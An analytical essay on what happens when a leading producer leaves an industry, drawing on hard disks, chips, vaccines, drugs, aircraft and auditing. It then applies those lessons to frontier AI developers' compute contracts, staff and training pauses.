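Igami and Uetake's data came from an industry publisher, TrendFocus, and covered worldwide sales and prices, each maker's market share, and every merger, closure and entry. Each month in their model, at most one randomly chosen firm gets to decide whether to close, invest in better production, offer to buy a rival or do nothing. The firms then sell their disks as in the Cournot model. Igami and Uetake inferred the cost of each kind of move from how often firms made it. For example, if mergers were common even though they added little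 profit, they must have been cheap.

They found that a firm's incentive to innovate rises steeply as the number of firms grows from one to three, then levels off. In an article for the LSE Business Review, they put the levelling off at four or five firms. Beyond that point, a strong firm hardly cares whether a thirteenth competitor survives, and a weak firm has little reason to invest because it expects to quit anyway.

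When a firm leaves a market of six, the others keep innovating at about the same rate, so the industry loses nearly all of the departed firm's effort. In a market of three, the remaining two firms also slow down, as in Lee and Wilde's model of an R&D race.

The result arises because firms plan ahead. A firm with one or two close rivals could fall behind for good if it doesn't invest, a risk a monopolist doesn't face. If a firm cared only about this month's profit, it would gain more from cutting its costs when it had fewer rivals, because it would sell more disks.

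A monopoly slows innovation in Igami and Uetake's model of hard disks but speeds it up in Goettler and Gordon's model of processors, mainly because the two models treat old products differently. People replace a computer because they want a faster processor or a new version of Windows, and hardly anyone buys a PC for its disk. Igami and Uetake therefore assume that disk makers don't compete with the disks they have already sold, so a monopolist has no competition. This seems reasonable for disks, and it suggests that the effect of an exit on progress depends on whether customers would buy again even without a better product.

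Igami and Uetake's study of hard disks defines innovation narrowly. In the model in their 2016 draft, a firm innovates when it improves its production compared with the rest of the industry. The main technical trend, called Kryder's law, is that the amount of data that fits on a given area of disk doubles about every year. The model takes this trend as given, whatever the number of firms, so the study couldn't detect slower growth in density caused by having fewer makers.

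Igami and Uetake simulated policies under which a regulator blocks any further merger once a certain number of firms remain. In American high-tech markets that number has been about three. From 1996 to 2011 regulators blocked none of the mergers that cut the number of competitors from five to four, a third of those from four to three, and all of those that would have left two or one. The table shows the simulated totals from their 2019 presentation, summed over the industry's life.

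| Regulator blocks mergers when | Mergers | Closures | Average number of firms | Innovations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm is left (no limit) | 6.1 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 45.5 |
| Two or fewer are left | 4.9 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 47.8 |
| Three or fewer are left | 4.2 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 48.8 |
| Six or fewer are left | 2.7 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 50.5 |

Raising the limit from three firms to six prevents about 1.5 mergers and causes about 1.4 more closures, so the average number of firms hardly changes. Firms stay in a declining industry partly because they hope to be bought, and without that hope they close sooner. Closures also lose more know-how than mergers, because in the model a merged firm keeps the better of the two firms' production methods and may improve on them by combining their engineers, while a firm that closes passes nothing on.

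With no limit, the industry makes 7% fewer innovations than under the usual rule. The average level of the best technology falls much less, from 13.73 to 13.62 on the model's scale, because many of the lost innovations would have come from firms catching up with the leader. But the 2016 draft estimated that abolishing the limit would reduce consumers' gains from the industry by 24%.

The researchers' estimate of the best limit on mergers changed as they revised their work. In the 2016 draft, they recommended blocking mergers once five firms remained. In the 2019 presentation, they found small gains from limits as high as six, and in the published article they concluded that three is about right. In every version, they concluded that allowing mergers down to two firms or one is a mistake.

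In 2011 and 2012 Seagate bought Samsung's hard disk business, Western Digital bought Hitachi's, and Toshiba took over Hitachi's production of desktop disks as a condition of approval. In *Mergers and Innovation*, Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2019) compared the companies' research spending, patents, number of new products and cost of storage to the user before and after these deals. Seagate improved on all four measures. Western Digital improved on some and got worse on others.

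This doesn't contradict the simulations, which predict little change in each firm's effort when five firms become three. An increase at Seagate also doesn't mean the industry did more research, because Samsung and Hitachi had stopped making disks. Other things changed at the same time. Disk sales had been falling since 2011 as people bought fewer desktop PCs, and flash memory was becoming a stronger alternative. China's competition authority also placed conditions on the two larger mergers, including restrictions on the companies' research.

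### GlobalFoundries and the most advanced chips

In August 2018 GlobalFoundries, an American company that makes chips for other firms, stopped developing its 7-nanometre process, then the newest generation of chip manufacturing. (The number is a trade label, and smaller numbers mean newer generations.) The company had decided that too few customers would use the process to repay its cost. It left the research race but stayed in business, and moved engineers to improving its older processes.

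GlobalFoundries' customers could turn to other manufacturers. AMD, a longtime customer, moved its most advanced chips to TSMC of Taiwan, the largest contract chipmaker, where it already had 7-nanometre designs under way. Its first 7-nanometre PC processors went on sale in July 2019. IBM took longer. It chose Samsung in December 2018, and its first server with a 7-nanometre processor did not appear until September 2021.

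When GlobalFoundries exited, the industry lost a possible third or fourth supplier of 7-nanometre chips and some pressure on the firms ahead of it. The exit did not reduce existing supply, because GlobalFoundries had not yet sold any of these chips. It did not set back the most advanced technology either, because TSMC had started mass-producing them months before.

GlobalFoundries' exit may have slowed TSMC. TSMC began mass production of 5-nanometre chips in 2020, 3-nanometre chips at the end of 2022 and 2-nanometre chips at the end of 2025, so the gaps between generations have grown from two years to three. Lee and Wilde's model predicts such a slowdown when a firm leaves the race. But each generation is harder to make than the last, and TSMC still competed with Samsung and Intel, so the exit was probably a minor cause at most.

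By 2025–26 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were making the most advanced chips, and TSMC made most of the ones other companies ordered. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, is behind, partly because export controls keep it from buying the best manufacturing equipment. Rapidus, a new Japanese company, is trying to join the leaders. If TSMC stopped now, Samsung and Intel would have far too little capacity to serve its customers, so the supply of advanced chips would fall and improvement would slow.

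## What separates exits that shrank output from exits that moved it

GlobalFoundries' exit hardly affected chip buyers, while urologists are still short of BCG after Sanofi's. The table compares eight exits from the six industries. "Short run" means roughly the first year, or the worst month where only that is known. The table omits the processor and hard disk simulations because no real firm exited in them.

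| Exit | Producers left | Spare capacity | Lead time | Scarce input | Could know-how move? | Could price rise? | Short-run replacement share | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough vaccine, 1984 | 1 | Little | Several months a batch | Kept by the makers that left | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Normal after 5 months, when one maker returned |
| Tetanus booster, 2001 | 1 nationwide | None | 11 months a batch | Lost | Unknown | Yes, fourfold | Below zero | Normal after 17 months |
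| BCG, 2012 | 1 | Some, soon used up | 3 months a batch, over 5 years for a plant | Lost | Unknown | Unknown | 43–67% | Still short |
| Cisplatin, 2022 | About 5 | Disputed | 1–2 years to change plants | Kept by Intas | Unknown | No | Just over half (both platinum drugs) | Shortage over in 2024, back in 2026 |
| Thiopental, 2011 | 0 | None | Unknown | Lost | Unknown | Unknown | 0% | No US maker since, other drugs used |
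| 737 MAX, 2019 | 1 | None | 4 years or more for an Airbus slot | Kept by Boeing | No | Unknown | About zero | Boeing returned, total still below 2018 |
| Andersen's audits, 2002 | 4 large firms | Unknown | Weeks to months | Freed | Yes, in whole teams | Yes | Close to 100% | Almost all audits moved |
| 7-nanometre chips, 2018 | 3 | Unknown | 11 months (AMD) to 3 years (IBM) | Kept by GlobalFoundries | Mostly no | Unknown | No sales to replace | Best technology unaffected |

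### Which conditions mattered most

The differences between these exits depend mostly on whether rivals could quickly get more of whatever limited their output. The other conditions, in order of importance, are whether the leader might return, whether the price could rise, and how many producers were left.

Andersen's exit was the only one that gave rivals what they lacked, because they needed trained auditors and its auditors were looking for work. When Sanofi left, Merck needed a sterile plant licensed to make BCG, and Sanofi's contaminated Toronto factory was no use to it. Wyeth's tetanus production needed major upgrades before anyone could have relied on it. Closing a specialised, licensed plant therefore destroyed the input the remaining maker was short of, and output stayed down until that maker could grow more product or build more plant.

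Andersen's small size surely made it easier to replace, but rivals don't always fill even a small gap. Andersen's rivals had to take on only about a fifth more clients, whereas Airbus would have had to nearly double its single-aisle deliveries and Merck to make two and a half to three times as much BCG for American patients. Yet Aventis needed to make only a third more tetanus vaccine to replace Wyeth, and it shipped less than before because it was having trouble in its own plant and a new batch took 11 months.

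In four of the eight exits, the departing firm kept its plant or staff. Connaught, Intas and Boeing later returned and supplied much of the recovery. While they were away, rivals gained little of their plant or staff and had a reason not to build capacity, since these firms might return. Such a halt can have a very low replacement share and still do little permanent damage. When plant is lost, rivals may replace more of the output at first, as Merck did by doubling its BCG deliveries, but the shortfall can last much longer.

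Higher prices did less to end shortages than standard theory predicts. The tetanus vaccine's price quadrupled, yet the shortage lasted 17 months after Wyeth's announcement, about as long as the cisplatin shortage, during which contracts held the price down. Higher prices could not make bacteria grow faster or shorten testing. Price matters more once existing plants are full and companies must decide whether to build new ones. In generic injectables, manufacturers never received the higher prices, though Galdin's simulations suggest that freeing prices alone would help only a little.

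The number of producers left is a poor guide on its own. In the simplest Cournot model the replacement share is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of firms before the exit:

- For the tetanus booster and the 737 MAX, n was two, which gives 50%. The actual shares were zero or lower.
- About six firms sold cisplatin, which gives 83%, compared with just over half in practice.
- Five large firms audited almost every big company, which gives 80%. The real figure was close to 100%, helped by a law that obliges companies to buy an audit.
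- For BCG, the model's 50% falls within the estimated range, but probably by coincidence, since Merck stopped expanding when its plant was full.

Concentration did harm when the remaining firms were already at capacity and newcomers were years away. Four remaining firms were enough when they could hire. The relevant number of suppliers can also vary by customer. After Andersen's exit, small companies had dozens of possible auditors, while large ones had four. According to GAO, 29% of Andersen's former clients with less than $100 million in assets went to an accounting firm outside the largest four, compared with 3% of those with assets between $1 billion and $5 billion.

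### Evidence from natural disasters

Eight exits are too few to show how general any of this is. Natural disasters are a better test, because a hurricane hits suppliers whether or not they are easy to replace. In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (2016), Barrot and Sauvagnat used 41 American disasters from 1980 to 2013 that each lasted less than 30 days and caused more than $1 billion of damage. They linked suppliers to 2,051 customer firms using the rule that listed companies must name any customer that accounts for more than a tenth of their sales.

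They treated a supplier as stricken if a disaster hit the county of its headquarters. They left out customers within 300 miles, because the same disaster might have hurt them directly. A year after the disaster, sales growth was 3.1 percentage points lower at customers with a stricken supplier than at those without one, against average growth of about 10%. Adding controls for each state and industry cut the estimate to 1.9 points, which is still large given that these suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' costs. Sales did not rebound later, so the loss was permanent.

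The losses were larger when the supplier made something specific, meaning hard to get elsewhere. The economists measured this in three ways.

| A supplier counts as specific if | Fall in customers' sales growth, specific supplier (points) | Other supplier (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Its industry makes differentiated goods rather than standard ones | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| It spends a high share of sales on research | 3.9 | 1.8 |
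| It has many recent patents | 3.9 | 2.0 |

The top row, which people usually quote, suggests that buyers replace standard goods almost completely. The other two rows show a smaller gap between standard and specific goods. Customers of a supplier with few patents still lost about half as much as customers of one with many, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on how specificity is measured.

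The damage also spread to the stricken suppliers' customers, which lost $2.40 in sales for each dollar the suppliers lost. Sales growth at the customers' other suppliers was 3.8 percentage points lower, because a factory that lacks one part buys less of its other inputs. Counting only the departed producer's missing units can therefore badly understate the loss to the wider economy.

Barrot and Sauvagnat argued on VoxEU that their results on disasters probably extend to other shocks to single firms, such as strikes. But a disaster interrupts a supplier for only a few quarters. A permanent exit gives customers a stronger reason to pay the cost of switching, so the results are most relevant to the first year after an exit. They are also based on sales, which reflect both prices and quantities.

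A later study with similar data and methods, *Multisourcing and Supply Chain Disruptions* (Bahal, Jenkins and Lenzo, 2025), extended the period to 2017 and the list to 52 disasters, and again found a drop of about three points. Customers that already bought the same kind of input from several suppliers lost 55–70% less. A smaller part of their supply was hit, and they bought about 3 points more from the unaffected suppliers in the same narrow industry. The benefit came from suppliers already in place, since companies did not systematically add new ones after a disaster.

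Alviarez, Fujiy and colleagues (2026), in *How Shocks Travel*, qualify the finding about specific inputs. They used shipping records to follow American importers whose foreign suppliers were in regions hit by the deadliest tenth of disasters. Imports of differentiated goods fell by 6 points at first and those of other goods by 4, but a year later the falls were 23 and 27 points respectively. They suggest that foreign suppliers are hard to replace whatever they make. They measured importers' purchases rather than their sales, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. After an exit, even a standard product may not be replaced quickly if finding and approving a new source takes time, as happened with cisplatin.

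The suppliers' exports recovered within about six quarters, while the importers' purchases stayed low for nearly two years. Importers that belonged to a multinational group lost about half as much as the others, 14 points compared with 30, probably because they could move orders between sister companies.

Some supply breaks are deliberate, which makes them more like a producer's choice to leave. Bermejo, Ghofrani and Villegas-Sanchez (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, studied companies that dropped suppliers after environmental, social or governance incidents. Although these companies could choose when to leave, their operating costs rose by 4.4% and their productivity fell by 3.6%. The harm was concentrated where the input was foreign or specialised.

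The estimated effect of a disruption also depends on how finely researchers define a product. Inoue and Todo (2025) simulated disruptions in Japanese supply networks, and *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (2026) reports that the share of firms forced to stop rose from about 11% to 23% when they matched inputs by product instead of by industry. A count of firms in the same industry includes many that don't make the missing item. Licence counts misled hospitals in the same way after Ben Venue closed.

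### Limits of the comparison

The eight exits are a biased sample. They were chosen because they are well documented, and people write about shortages far more than about smooth replacements. Most of the drugs that Ben Venue's sister firm sold did not run short after the plant closed, and nobody wrote a history of those. Rivals probably replace more of the lost output after a typical exit than the table suggests, although many of the exits that cause no shortage are small.

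Five of the eight exits involve American drugs or vaccines, which share a regulator, strict plant licences and long tests. Lead times and licences may look so important partly because most of the evidence comes from medicine.

Inspectors, regulators or prosecutors forced Sanofi, Intas, Boeing and Andersen to stop, and Wyeth faced expensive repairs under a federal agreement. Forced exits usually come without notice, so rivals have no time to build stocks or hire. The same crackdown may also slow the rivals, as it did in vaccines. A leader that left by choice could announce it a year ahead, and the replacement share might then be higher. But that leader would probably keep its staff, and Andersen's rivals gained so much because Andersen's staff had to leave.

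With eight cases and six conditions, many rankings would fit the table. The ranking above rests mainly on a few contrasts, such as the one between Andersen and the 737 MAX, and on reports of what held the remaining producers back. The argument for ranking lead time above price is fairly strong for the first year but much weaker for later years, because nobody has recorded prices during most of the long shortages.

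### Questions for a new case

Someone judging a new exit could ask these questions in order:

1. What would buyers lose (units, a service or the pace of improvement), and how long can they wait for it?
2. What keeps the remaining producers from making more today? If nothing does, go straight to question 6.
3. Will the exit free whatever they lack, and can they use it? If they can, expect most of the output to move within months.
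4. If not, how long would it take to add more, and do rivals expect the leader to stay away for longer than that?
5. Can the price rise, and will the extra money reach whoever expands?
6. Would the remaining producers earn more by holding back? This is most likely when only one or two are left and newcomers are years away.
7. Do the remaining producers depend on the leader for parts or ideas, or face the same regulator or supplier problem that stopped it? If so, the replacement share could even be negative.

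## Frontier AI developers measured against the same conditions

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, led the field for most of 2026. Google, Meta and SpaceX, the Elon Musk company that makes Grok, have also spent billions of dollars in the field. None of the five has left for good, so any answers to the questions drawn from past exits can only be forecasts.

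### Use and progress

A frontier developer produces two kinds of output. It runs finished models that answer questions and do tasks for paying customers, and we can count that use in units, as we count doses or aircraft. It also trains new models, and the output of that work is progress, which an exit can delay.

A halt can stop one output without stopping the other. A company that stops training can keep selling the models it has, and a company that withdraws a model from sale can keep using it for research. Outsiders may not know when a capability first exists. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published in December by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives scores for the company's models since 2023. They include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November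 model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest one on sale.

Customers would notice a loss of access immediately, because they can't stockpile answers and programmers often have many AI agents (programs that work through a task for minutes or hours) running at the same time. But customers can also switch quickly, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time.

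Some customers seem to have switched developers when rivals' models improved. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew by 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown largely to a period when rivals' models had become better in practice. Customers who leave when a model falls behind would presumably leave just as fast if it disappeared, provided that rivals had the capacity to serve them.

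### How many developers, and how far apart

The number of producers depends on how good a model has to be to count. The commentary *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 only five companies had been able to spend the billions that a leading model costs, and just two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, were setting the pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Both counts are reasonable, because many companies can supply a model good enough for routine work but very few could be first with a new capability.

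The lead has changed often. Second Thoughts reports that most insiders thought Anthropic was ahead in late 2025 and early 2026, and that OpenAI had roughly caught up by spring. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic struggling against OpenAI's newer models in the third quarter. Companies that overtake each other within a year can't be very far apart. If rivals keep the same pace, a leader's exit can delay a capability by no more than its lead, so one exit from this group would probably delay progress by months rather than years.

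Nobody can measure these leads to the nearest month. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* combines many tests into one score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154, with an uncertainty range of about 152 to 158. On a similar index that Anthropic uses, its Sonnet models rose from 130 to 140 between June 2024 and February 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). At that rate, Gemini's uncertainty range covers about five months of progress. The two indexes may not share a scale, and progress has been faster since, so the range now probably covers less time. Even so, a two-month lead would be hard to tell from no lead.

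The ranking also depends on what is measured. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4.5 scored 137. A developer that looked behind in pretraining could therefore have more capable models.

Chinese developers are further back. Second Thoughts puts the gap at about eight months, longer than the usual estimate of three to six, because Chinese models do better on tests than in real use. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls for many years of slowdown and says the American lead over China is far shorter than that. Several Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A halt could not take away copies that people already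 have, so these models are a small reserve for customers who can accept weaker models and find chips to run them.

### Who owns the computing power

Compute, the computing power used to train and run models, is the main limit on how many customers developers can serve today. The world's stock of AI chips was doubling every seven months in spring 2026, but Second Thoughts reported that demand was growing faster. Developers were tightening usage limits, and Anthropic's service often broke down. Rents for four-year-old Nvidia chips had been falling but had started to rise sharply. Memory chips were also scarce, and one analyst expected AI to take 69% of the world's output of the main type in 2027.

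Suppose a developer with a third of all capacity stopped serving customers and left its chips idle. The others would have to grow by half to restore total use to its old level, which would take about four months if their capacity doubled every seven months. Total use would still be a third lower than it would have been without the exit, because the others would have grown that much anyway. If the idle chips went to the other developers, most of the loss would disappear.

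Some developers own their chips and others rent them. Google had almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, and SpaceX built its own data centres. Anthropic rents nearly everything. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

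The best example of capacity moving from one developer to another came in May 2026, when SpaceX agreed to rent its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic. The site held more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. SpaceX moved its training to a newer site, where it was working on its next model, Grok 5. It described the deal as a way to make money from "unused compute capacity". Anthropic planned to use the chips mostly to serve Claude subscribers.

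The transfer took weeks. According to SpaceX's share-offering documents, quoted in Willison (2026), capacity would build up during May and June. That is much closer to how quickly Andersen's auditors changed firms than to the years airlines would have waited for an Airbus. It was also an easy case, because Anthropic already ran its models on Nvidia chips and SpaceX did not need these chips.

### Where a halted developer's chips would go

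Anthropic has disclosed more about its contracts than developers usually do, because it is preparing to sell shares to the public and filed its *Form S-1* (2026) with the American securities regulator in October. The table lists its four largest disclosed suppliers. The terms come from Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, except Google's amount, which comes from a later amendment to the filing that Sean (2026) describes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

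| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to 2033 | Same rule, but it can cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 90 days' notice, once fixed periods end in January and March 2027 |

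If Anthropic stopped using compute, the chips it rents from SpaceX would be the first to go to other uses. Anthropic expected to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026 and could end the contracts by mid-2027. SpaceX could then use the chips for Grok or rent them out again, and in a shortage it would surely find a tenant. SpaceX, a competitor, can also cancel on the same terms, so it could take back much of Anthropic's capacity even if Anthropic did not stop.

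Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses their chips, so the contracts give it little reason to leave those chips idle. Spread evenly from October 2026, the three minimums come to about $3 billion a month. Anthropic presumably spends more than that, so SpaceX receives at most about half of what Anthropic pays the four companies.

But the chips stay in the suppliers' buildings, and all three suppliers sell AI products of their own. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs". If Anthropic stopped sending them work, they could probably use the chips for their own products, such as Google's Gemini, or rent them to someone else, while still charging Anthropic. The disclosed terms do not make clear whether Anthropic could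 require its unused capacity to stay switched off, so a developer that wanted its halt to reduce total compute would have to negotiate that.

Not every rival could use every chip right away. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, using software that it says took years of investment to build. A developer used to Nvidia chips could take over SpaceX's sites quickly but would need time to adapt its programs to Google's or Amazon's chips. Google and Amazon are each best placed to use their own chips immediately.

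Anthropic could also keep its chips in use by serving customers. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project treats this as the natural use for compute that a training pause frees. It suggests that a government could enforce a pause by requiring developers to use all of that compute for outside customers or leave it idle. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of a milder policy, in which a developer cuts research on new capabilities from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%.

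On those numbers, the developer could serve more than two and a half times as many requests after the cut. A halt in training would therefore increase total use for a while, and rivals might lose customers to the developer that had stopped. That would leave them less money for research, though a rival with the newest model could win its customers back within a few months.

A complete exit would be expensive. Anthropic owed $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Mowshowitz reports that the company has about $131 billion in hand. With no revenue, and with payments spread evenly after the first year, that money would cover these commitments for about a year and a half, before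 counting salaries. Cancelling the SpaceX contracts would make it last longer. Halting only training would be much easier to afford, because Anthropic earned about two dollars in the second quarter for every dollar it spent on compute.

### If a chipmaker stopped instead

Other developers can use the chips that an exiting developer leaves behind, but they would all lose future chips if a chipmaker exited. This is clearest for TSMC, because Samsung and Intel have far too little capacity to replace it.

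The chips already in data centres would keep working, as old aircraft did during the grounding of the 737 MAX, but they would make up for much less of the lost supply. Because the stock of AI chips doubles every seven months, a complete stop in new supply would leave the world with half the expected compute after seven months and a quarter after fourteen. Airlines keep planes for decades, so a year without deliveries barely changes the size of their fleets.

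Researchers would feel this too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same labour, progress would be about 27% slower with half the compute and 46% slower with a quarter, and that would apply to all developers at once. By the same formula, a rival that took over enough chips to raise its research compute by half would speed up by about 20%. The exponents are one analyst's assumption, so these figures show only the rough size of each effect.

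The effect on total output depends on which part of the supply chain stops. Nvidia designs chips but hires other companies, such as TSMC, to make them. If Nvidia stopped, its share of TSMC's production lines would become available, and Second Thoughts notes that chip factories can switch easily to new designs. AMD, Google and Amazon could use much of that capacity, although customers would have to adapt their software. If TSMC itself stopped, its factories would be the scarce input, and no rival could use them unless it bought them and kept their staff.

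The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. If it stopped selling them, existing factories could keep producing, so developers would notice little for the first year or so. After that, chipmakers could not expand much, and a new supplier would probably need many years to match ASML's machines. Such an exit would most resemble Sanofi's departure from the BCG market.

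### Prices and the wish to hold back

Higher prices reach AI developers much more directly than they reached the makers of generic cancer drugs. Developers set their own prices, and in spring 2026 several were moving from flat monthly fees to charges based on use. If one left, the others could raise prices at once and bid more for chips. That would attract new supply only after a delay, because data centres and chips take time to build.

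A surviving developer could also charge more and expand less, as the rivals do in the Cournot model. This is a weak strategy in the market for using AI models, because customers can turn to several other suppliers or to open-weight models. Progress could slow if one developer were left alone at the frontier, since it would have less reason to hurry, as in Lee and Wilde's research race. This is unlikely while two or three companies remain close together. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed to automate its own research. A developer that believes this will not slow down because one of several competitors has left.

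### Staff and secrets

Know-how moves between AI developers mostly through people who change companies, because the leading American companies now publish few of their methods. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep out details that "could accelerate other AI developers".

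Staff do change employers. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, Amodei describes hiring thousands of people, many of whom had turned down other companies, and Second Thoughts reports that key staff were leaving SpaceX's AI business. Most of the leading American companies have offices in California, where most non-compete agreements are unenforceable. Unlike the firms that hired Andersen's partners, a rival could therefore recruit a California researcher without paying for a release, though trade-secret law still limits what the researcher may reveal.

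A halt alone does not make a developer's staff available to rivals. Andersen's rivals could hire whole offices because the firm was breaking up, while Boeing kept its workers through the grounding. A developer that paused training for a stated time, kept selling its models and had more than $100 billion in the bank could also keep most of its researchers by moving them to safety work or to improving existing products. Some would probably still leave because they wanted to build new models, and more would go the longer the halt lasted. A forced and permanent shutdown would be more like Andersen's, and rivals could then get experienced teams as well as chips.

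Some of the know-how is now in the models. METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, after allowing for the extra compute that Anthropic would have had reason to give its researchers as AI made them more productive. On either estimate, part of the company's speed comes from AI models that a rival can't acquire by hiring its staff.

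Rivals can also use that tool. Engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Claude to Google's own coding tools, and several reportedly threatened to leave if Google made them switch, according to Second Thoughts. If Anthropic stopped selling Claude, that would slow some of the people who were supposed to replace Anthropic's output. If Anthropic only stopped training new models, they could keep using the existing ones, at least until better ones came out.

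### Followers that learn from leaders

Followers also depend on leaders through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This gives a developer some of the stronger model's abilities without knowledge of how its maker produced them. Second Thoughts argues that Chinese developers benefit from distillation and from concentrating on areas where American models have already succeeded, and concludes that progress in China might slow if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. The AI Futures Project uses the same argument to support pacing American companies even without a treaty, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

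The size of this effect depends on who stops and how. If only one of two close leaders stops, followers can learn from the other, and their dependence on leaders makes almost no difference. If all the leaders stop training but keep selling access to their models, followers can still distil those models. A follower eight months behind could keep its pace for about eight months, until it caught up. If half of its pace had come from copying, it would then slow to half speed. If the leaders instead withdrew their models from sale, followers would immediately lose access to them and would have only the outputs they had already collected to learn from.

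Nobody has yet measured how much of the followers' pace comes from copying well enough to settle this example. Chinese companies have strong researchers of their own, and Second Thoughts gives chip export controls and a shortage of investment as major reasons they lag. If a lack of compute holds them back, a pause in the United States would slow them less than the argument about distillation suggests. Amodei, who leads Anthropic, acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and says the company has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

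### Does cheaper training lower the barrier to entry?

Kaplan's paper raises the question of whether a new company could replace a leading developer that exits. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10^26 operations each (single calculations, such as multiplications). According to Radar Digital, Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more capability from the same compute, and argues that training compute is no longer enough to judge what a model can do. The Sonnet models show how much the later stages of training can add. Three versions predicted text almost equally well, but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

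A run of 10^26 operations is not very large by current standards. If an Nvidia chip of the kind in Colossus 1 sustains about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 220,000 of them would finish the run in about 13 days. At $1.25 billion a month for the site, the run would cost roughly $550 million. The cost is probably lower, because the monthly fee also paid for some chips at SpaceX's newer site. Hundreds of start-ups have raised more than $100 million, so a few might afford a run like this.

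backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worried about exactly this. Many proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring the largest collections of chips, and they would fail if smaller, unmonitored ones were enough. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, so the strongest Claude models may well have used more. Anthropic has drawn a similar lesson for regulation. Since June it has recommended that rules for large developers apply from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold it used to support, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). It also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, in which case a newcomer would need more operations to reach the same result.

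The final training run is also a small part of the total cost. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 alone, about ten times the cost of the run in the example, though much of that went on serving customers. Finding better methods takes many experiments that use compute, and Tadepalli's formula gives research compute nearly as much weight as research labour. The 10^26 figure therefore covers only a run that uses known methods, and a newcomer without them would have to pay for the experiments needed to find them as well.

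Davidson (2026) describes a further obstacle in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Many improvements help much only in large models. In one invented example, a design makes a tiny training run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one four times as efficient. A company that can afford only small experiments could test that design, see hardly any benefit and drop it. Developers with large research budgets would keep finding improvements that it missed.

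Algorithmic progress shifts the barrier to entry from the cost of the final training run towards secret methods and large-scale experiments. It lowers the barrier for a company that hires experienced researchers from a leader, because they know some of the leader's methods, and raises it for a company that can learn only from published papers. It also favours leading developers, who can use their best unreleased models to develop the next improvement. If a leader stopped training, its nearest rivals would keep this advantage, and a new entrant would probably still start many months behind them.

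## Withdrawals and training halts by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have each refused to serve some customers, and in 2026 each paused part of its training. After a refusal to sell, we can ask where the customers went and what they got there. The effect of a training halt is much harder to observe.

### OpenAI's cut-off of China, 2024

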